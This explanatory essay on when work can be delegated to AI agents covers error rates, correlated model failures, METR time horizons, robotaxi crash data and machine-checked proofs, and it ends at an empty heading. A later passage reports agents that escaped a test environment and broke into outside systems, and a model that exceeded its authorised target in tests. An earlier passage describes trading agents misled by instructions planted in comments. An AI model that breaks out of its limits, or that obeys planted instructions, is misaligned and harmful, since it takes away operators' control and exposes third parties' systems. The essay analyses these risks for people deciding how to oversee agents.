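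A company that pays 200 bills a week could collect 4,800 trials in 24 weeks, but its supplier might replace the model before then, and the old model's record would be weaker evidence about the new one. For a decision that comes up ten times a year, collecting as many trials would take 480 years. Decisions that are both rare and grave tolerate the least error, and they also give an agent the fewest chances to show that it is reliable enough. Missile defence is an example, since a battery may go years without firing. Simulations can supply more trials, but they are informative only to the extent that they resemble real attacks.

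Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use 3/n when a suspected side effect did not appear in trials, and advise against estimating its frequency from the cases people happen to report. A company that counts only the payment errors its suppliers complain about is relying on the same kind of report. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A payment to a fraudster may look fine until the real supplier asks for its money, so a payment trial should last long enough for that to happen.

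The trials must also be independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may not be, because software that misreads one is likely to misread them all. In the worst case, 4,800 invoices from 40 suppliers count as only 40 trials, and finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 7%.

### Errors that every copy makes

Two agents can have the same average error rate and carry very different risks. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year with an agent that gets 0.05% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about five a year, costing around $50,000, and more than a dozen would be very unusual. A second agent, whose errors all come together, could have the same average by making no errors in 1,999 years out of 2,000 and getting every payment wrong in the remaining year, at a cost of $100 million. That agent could bankrupt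 the company, and it would almost certainly pass a trial first.

Real agents are somewhere in between, but copies of one model are probably closer to the second case than a team of clerks is, since a forgery that fools one copy is likely to fool the others. Insurers worry about this too, because they depend on their customers not all making claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that a shared weakness could disrupt all AI agents within a short time.

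Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. One defence is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer that most of the programs give. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers write software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even in different programming languages and with models from different companies.

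Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good ones could outvote it. Voting is better at removing errors unique to one program than errors that most programs share.

Similar patterns appear when language models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may not be on real errors, because a very accurate model's remaining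 "errors" can include correct answers to questions where the answer key is wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of how independent a set of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

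Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much extra agents can help. If each agent's deviations have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with the others' deviations, the variance of the average over N agents is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for one model was 0.021. Averaging even a very large number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. The test counted as a deviation anything that the gap between price and true value did not explain, so some deviations may have been sensible reactions to other information.

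Errors were more correlated among more capable models, as Kim and colleagues also found. A better model may make fewer errors, but finding a second model that catches them may be harder.

### One error leading to another

The rule also assumes that each error does its damage separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, so people have little time to step in. Tight coupling therefore reduces d, the chance of undoing an error in time, and increases L, because the loss includes the failures that follow.

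Linked agents can be coupled in this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error can spread unnoticed to others, often with wider consequences at each step. It cites a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Errors can also build up when a single agent works through many steps. A company can loosen the coupling by holding each payment for a day, which gives its clerks time to stop a bad batch.

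### Losses with no limit or no price

Estimating E from experience works badly when a few errors are much worse than the rest. Suppose an agent that tidies a computer system sometimes deletes a file it should have kept. This nearly always costs $10, but once in 100,000 errors the file is the company's only customer database, worth $10 million. The rare case adds $100 to the average cost of an error, so E is about $110. A manager who looked at the first 1,000 errors would almost certainly estimate E at $10 and check the agent's work far too little.

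If the possible loss has no upper limit, E may not be finite, in which case the rule would justify review at any cost. The rule also fails if people can't agree on a monetary value for the loss, as with a death or a wrongful arrest.

A fixed limit is more useful in these cases. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as the amount or the account number, and comparing it with the upper bound from testing rather than the observed average. Software that exceeds any one limit isn't allowed to work without review, however good its overall score, so a thousand correctly read addresses can't make up for a wrong account number. Someone still has to choose the limit, which takes much the same judgment as choosing a price, and a very strict limit again makes it hard to find enough trials.

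### Adversaries who look for the error

An agent's error rate on ordinary bills is a poor guide to its error rate on bills designed to cause errors. Suppose an agent mishandles an unusual layout that appears on one genuine bill in 10,000. The error rate from this flaw is 0.01%, well below the break-even rate. But a fraudster who discovers the layout can use it on every bill they send, to every company that uses the same agent. The fraudster may be able to search for the layout on a private copy of the agent, where failed attempts alert nobody.

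Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which some traders were AI agents and the rest bought and sold at random. Under normal conditions, adding AI agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. In another test, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Because the comments included instructions, the test partly measured how readily agents follow instructions in what they read, a tendency an attacker could also exploit.

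For tasks that attract adversaries, a company should therefore estimate p from deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, and assume that attackers will repeat whatever works. A long run of correct payments to honest suppliers is not much evidence about how often attacks will succeed or be repeated.

### Losses that fall on other people

An operator that uses the rule to minimise its own costs will leave out losses that fall on others. Suppose a lender's agent wrongly rejects a loan application. The lender loses $200 in profit, while the applicant loses a house purchase and $20,000. If a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the lender's break-even error rate is about 3%. Counting the applicant's loss as well reduces it to about 0.03%, so a lender that considers only its own losses will skip worthwhile checks when the error rate is between the two. The difference can be even larger with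 weapons, since a cheap, expendable drone costs its operator little when it fails but may kill a bystander.

Errors are especially hard on people when many operators share them, because those affected can't go elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't a measure of error, but a qualified applicant whom one model underrated would probably have done poorly with the others too.

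The law can move part of the loss back to the operator. In SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, the federal government has paid for all the benefits, even though states decide who receives them (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). From October 2027, a state whose over- and underpayments add up to 6% or more of its benefits must pay a share of the total, starting at 5%. For a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, moving from just below the limit to just above it would cost $50 million.

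Checking applications before payment is now worth much more to such a state. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of doing it. In one, a statistical model picked out risky cases for staff to search. In the other, AI also flagged specific discrepancies for them to check. The first method cost about seven times as much as the second, assuming the AI flagged 80% of the errors visible in the documents and 80% of its flags were correct. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this well on real SNAP cases.

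The penalty makes states care about errors, but their interests still differ from those of the households. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the cost, which would protect their budgets but harm people who need food. Unlike a company that accepts a 0.06% chance of losing its own money, a family that misses a month of benefits did not choose the risk and may get nothing from the savings. Even if the penalty equalled the full harm, whether the risk is acceptable to the family would depend on things the rule doesn't include, such as whether they had a say, can appeal, or will be compensated.

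## Does a narrow task make an agent more dependable?

An operator who can't accept an agent's errors can wait for a better agent or give the current one a narrower task. How much a narrower task helps depends on whether the operator limits the agent's goal, operating domain or permissions.

A narrow goal makes an agent easier to test. "Match this bill to an order" has one right answer for nearly every bill, so a tester can write down the answers in advance and compare them with the agent's. "Keep our suppliers happy" could lead an agent to do so many different things that a test would cover only a few of them.

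A narrow operating domain means fewer unfamiliar inputs. A test on invoices from 40 suppliers may be worth only 40 independent trials, however many invoices it includes, because invoices from the same supplier tend to share a template. But if the company limits the agent to those 40 suppliers, the test covers every template in the domain, and a clean result is much more reassuring. This works only if a person or other software detects when an invoice comes from a new supplier or an existing supplier changes its layout.

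Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, though they don't make it more accurate. Suppose the payment agent can pay only known suppliers, and at most $500 at a time. If the company still recovers half of its wrong payments at a cost of $100 each, an error costs $300 on average instead of $10,050, and checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2% instead of 0.06%. The company would also need a daily limit, since an agent that repeats a $500 mistake 40 times loses $20,000.

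A task can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. An agent assigned to fix one software bug has a narrow goal, but if it holds the administrator's password, its permissions are broad.

### How errors compound

Even a narrow task can be long. If every step has to succeed and steps fail independently, an agent that gets each step right with probability s completes n steps with probability s^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, an agent would have to get about 99.99% of steps right.

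This calculation underestimates the reliability of an agent that can recover from mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Most work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by running the agent on over a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve that relates its success to the human time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

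A task also counts as long only if its parts are connected. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying a thousand bills is likewise a short task repeated. A mistake on one bill needn't affect the next, although the chance of at least one mistake still grows with the number of bills.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

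The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

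### From half the time to nearly always

Few operators would accept an agent that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate what an agent can do more reliably. He assumed that it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material. For an agent with a 50% horizon of T, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

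S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for t gives the longest task the agent can complete with probability p:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. The table also applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

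| Required success rate | Longest task with an 8-hour horizon | Longest task with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 12 hours 53 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

In the original payment example, where checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.06%, the agent with the 40-hour horizon could work unchecked only on tasks that take a person up to about two minutes. This assumes payments are like METR's software tasks, and they may well not be.

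The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord thought this hinted that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. He presented the constant rate as roughly true for one set of tasks and left open whether it held for others.

Later evidence counts against it. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

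S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1, but when κ is lower, the failure rate falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind and wrote in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, it does better on long tasks than the original model predicts. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, it would succeed 27–35% of the time rather than 25%. But with the 50% horizon fixed, a falling failure rate has to start higher, so the agent does worse on short tasks. The correction therefore lowers the estimated length of task an agent can do with high reliability. With Hamilton's values, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a limit of between 25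 seconds and about four minutes, depending on the value used.

Zhao argues that curves like these can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents tend to fail those early, so the average failure rate can fall with length even if the rate within every task is constant or rising. Running each task several times gives more information. Zhao analyzed repeated runs in METR's data and found that, for the five leading models in METR's original release, the results fit a rising failure rate better than a falling one. The finding rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's newer release it depends on how METR obtained the human times. It could also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

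An operator may not need to settle this argument. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, around its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an average of 50% is a poor guide to any particular task. This is a good argument for delegating narrow, recurring tasks, because an operator can run the same one many times and find out which group it is in. That is hard to do with a varied stream of work.

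Cutting a long task into short pieces may help less than either formula implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. A three-minute piece of a half-hour job could therefore be nearly as hard for an agent as the whole job. The seven-minute estimate also falls in this range, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

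### Messier work

METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs fit this description less well. In its original paper, METR noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Those agents are now old, but in later work METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

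Horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The gap persists in the newest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects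 of an employee. Both organisations do unusually demanding work, so an agent might do better in an ordinary office. But a week-long horizon on clean software tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent can do a vaguer task that takes a person an hour.

### Tasks that are easy for people

Managers often start with the tasks that people find simplest, assuming that these will be simple for an agent too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 544 questions that most people can answer. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

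The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions and checked whether a model answered every version correctly on every try. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of them got at least one correct answer in every family, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

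Compounding could explain much of the drop. Four independent answers, each with a 96–98% chance of being right, would all be right 85–92% of the time. The result still matters to an operator, because an agent that does a simple task a hundred times a day needs to be right every time.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so its scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The exam also tests single answers, whereas an agent might check its work or use tools.

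Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped models much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that eight models all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in three separate runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, did worse than an older rival at perceiving colours, so a model that is better overall may be worse at the one thing a task requires.

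A task is not safe to delegate to an agent just because people find it simple. Reading a bill is the easiest part of paying it for a clerk, but an agent may misread a smudged account number. Visual problems of this kind cause most of these errors, and a second model may misread the number too.

### Robotaxis and the limits of a domain

The best field evidence on narrow operating domains comes from robotaxis. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded to other cities. Its cars drive without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. No car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

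By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

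Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from reports that US regulators require, with human crashes in police records from the counties where it operates. It counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it leaves out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, it gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. Police records miss about a third of injury crashes because people don't report them, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes its cars look slightly worse by comparison.

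The comparison also favors the cars in other ways. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so there is no occupant to injure. This probably explains little of the difference, since crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags work in an empty car. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

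The cars can also request information from a remote worker when they meet a confusing or unusual situation. The crash record is therefore evidence about cars with remote help, not about cars that must handle every situation alone.

An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. But the institute relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage,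 so outsiders can't tell whether their cars do as well.

The evidence is much weaker for some places than for others. In Austin, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 21.1 million miles. Dividing 3 by the mileage, as with error-free trials, gives an upper bound of 0.14 crashes per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, they had none in 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22. Atlanta's record on serious injuries is too short to show that the cars are safer there, so the case for using them there depends partly on how much Atlanta resembles the other cities. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison, so its results give little support for using the cars on a freeway in a blizzard.

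City driving is unpredictable even within a fixed area, so a narrow domain isn't necessarily simple. Limiting where its cars go lets Waymo gather millions of miles of data in the conditions they will face, and compare the cars with local drivers. But nobody has run the same cars on every kind of road, so the data can't separate the narrow domain's effect on safety from that of good sensors and software.

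### Abilities the task doesn't need

Waymo's driving system is built only to drive, so its mistakes are driving mistakes, such as misjudging a junction. A general-purpose agent whose only task is to pay invoices may still be able to write software, browse the web and find weaknesses in a computer network.

A single-purpose system can fail in fewer ways, but it isn't necessarily accurate. A drone trained to recognise one kind of object can still mistake something else for it. To limit how a general-purpose agent can fail, the operator has to rely on permissions and on the agent complying with them. The agent's extra abilities matter most when an attacker redirects it or when it can't complete its task in the intended way. If it can't get a payment approved, for example, it might ask a clerk for help, but it might also look for a way around the approval.

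OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show that agents given a narrow task can still act outside it. In July, its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, CTech reports. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. Paubox quotes OpenAI as saying that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The company said they seemed to be trying to solve the test rather than to cause wider harm.

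In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), it did so only after Reuters reported the incident, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It also said its disclosure practices "need to expand", CTech reports.

If OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach is right, a narrow goal did nothing to contain the agents. It may even have made matters worse, since an agent pursuing one measurable result has little reason to take anything else into account. The boundary around the test was supposed to limit what the agents could reach, but they were skilled enough to get past it. OpenAI's account warrants some caution, because a company has an interest in describing its agents as overzealous rather than malicious.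 Calling the agents "hyperfocused" also describes their behavior better than it explains it.

OpenAI has since tried to make its models better at staying within their limits. It built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may try to exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model may behave better in a test than in real work. Even 300 attempts without a violation would leave a true rate of up to 1% plausible.

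An operator can avoid depending entirely on the agent's restraint by enforcing limits somewhere the agent can't change them. The $500 payment cap works only as long as the agent obeys if it is just a line in the agent's instructions. If the bank rejects larger payments, the cap holds even when the agent disobeys, unless the agent can also break into the bank's systems. The company could go further and replace the agent with single-purpose software that reads bills and matches them to orders. That software might need more help with unusual bills, but it couldn't look for another way to pay them.

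## When do clear success criteria make delegation safe?

People can use an agent they don't fully trust by limiting what it can do or by testing each result before acting on it. Suppose a customer sends a company $7,912.46 without saying which of its ten unpaid invoices the money covers. Ten invoices can be combined in 1,023 ways, so finding the right ones could take a clerk a while. But if an agent proposes four of them, the clerk can add them up in seconds. Even if the agent were wrong most of the time, it would hardly matter, because the clerk would reject every combination with the wrong total.

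Checking can replace trust in this way if the test captures what people want, rejects bad results, costs little and comes before any harm.

The clerk's test meets all four conditions, but it stops working if the customer has 60 unpaid invoices. With ten invoices of varied amounts, the chance that some wrong combination matches the total to the cent is only about one in a thousand. With 60, hundreds of billions of combinations could match, so the agent can easily pass the test with the wrong invoices. The test is as clear as before and almost as easy to run, but passing it no longer shows that the agent found the invoices the customer meant to pay.

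People can also choose the right criterion and apply it badly, like a clerk who is supposed to pay only genuine invoices but barely looks at them. Other tasks are ruled out because checking the results takes too much work. To be sure that an agent's summary of 200 contracts hasn't left out an important clause, a lawyer might have to read all 200, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Some checks come too late. A radar can confirm that an interceptor hit something only after the hit, and a hit doesn't establish that the attack was lawful.

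How strict a test has to be depends on how bad the agent is. Suppose the agent is right with probability q, and the test accepts every good result and catches a share r of the bad ones. The share of accepted results that are bad is:

B = (1 − q)(1 − r) / [q + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

| Agent is right | Test catches 80% | Test catches 99% | Test catches 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 64% bad | 8.3% bad | 0.09% bad |
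| 50% of the time | 17% bad | 1.0% bad | 0.01% bad |
| 90% of the time | 2.2% bad | 0.11% bad | 0.001% bad |

When checked by the strictest test, an agent that is usually wrong lets through slightly fewer bad results than an agent that is right nine times in ten and is checked by a test that catches 99% of bad results. However, the weaker agent needs about ten attempts for each accepted result. If the test catches only 80% of bad results, which is about what human inspectors manage, most of the weaker agent's accepted results are bad.

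### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, earlier theorems and axioms (statements accepted without proof), and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely. It applies the same check regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it.

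This mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. Anyone can quickly check a proposed choice, but trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

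Computer scientists had good reasons to believe something like this. More than 50 years of effort had produced algorithms that were still exponential in the worst case and barely better than brute force, according to Beame's *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024). OpenAI's result was an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that one of its models had found the core algorithm without human input.

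The Lean proof made it possible to confirm the theorem without relying on the system that claimed it. Without such a proof, a surprising claim from a system known to make mistakes would normally deserve a lot of doubt.

But the kernel guarantees only that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that this is the theorem they meant. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they have to check that the formal statement describes 3-SAT correctly, covers the hardest cases and counts steps realistically. If a single "step" could include unlimited work, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. They also have to check the axioms, because an author can add one that assumes the conclusion. Even the right theorem may not be what a particular user needs. This one concerns running times as problems grow without limit, so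 a company that wants faster scheduling software would have to test the algorithm on its own schedules.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. In summer 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in the release that lists twelve main results, with the location of each and the axioms it uses. A reader has to check twelve statements and read the definitions behind them, instead of checking 249 pages. The file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze pointed out that peer review had not begun.

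OpenAI said it had spent under $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Such failures wouldn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but they would raise the average cost of a solution, to as much as $20,000 if only one attempt in ten succeeded.

Without a formal proof, checking takes much more human effort. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the experts thought the result would have been less convincing if people hadn't cleaned up the AI's work. Mathematicians probably can't give hundreds of results at once the attention they gave this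 famous problem.

Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Judging the proof by examining the agents would have been hard, but nobody had to, because the software Lean checked the result.

Judging the formal statement itself can still take expertise. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of a proof in quantum physics while the 1,147-page written version was still unreleased. They could know that the formal theorem was true without the written version, but they still needed to know whether its definitions matched the physics. It would be more reassuring if somebody other than OpenAI had chosen the physicists.

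### Code that passes its tests

Software also has automatic tests, which take few resources and run before anyone uses the code. But they check the program only on the cases somebody thought to include, and they usually don't check whether other programmers can understand the code.

METR measured this gap in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed human-written tests on 38% of the tasks. METR also had people review the code by the standards the projects apply to contributors, and none of it was good enough to accept as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix code that had passed the tests, about a third of the time people took to do the tasks themselves.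 The agent therefore saved some work, but a company that used the code without fixing it would have had to deal with the faults later.

That study was small and the model is now old. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

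Maintainers aren't consistent either. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate to allow for this. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. With a round of feedback, many of the rejected changes might have been accepted. So the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do. Maintainers would want roughly half of the code that passes the tests.

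### Work that only people can grade

Many jobs have no automatic test. Epoch AI, a research group, graded the results by hand when its staff tried to automate their own work in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

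In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment.

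Hong reports that in the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, so an employer who relied on the index would have missed a large difference in how useful the models were at Epoch. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points in about six weeks, so these failures may not last long.

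Epoch has already dropped one task from the test because it had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Charts also suit delegation because a person can reject an ugly or cluttered one at a glance, though checking the numbers behind it takes longer.

In a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. That is rapid progress, but a client would still have been worse off with the agent's work on most projects.

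### When the answer key is wrong

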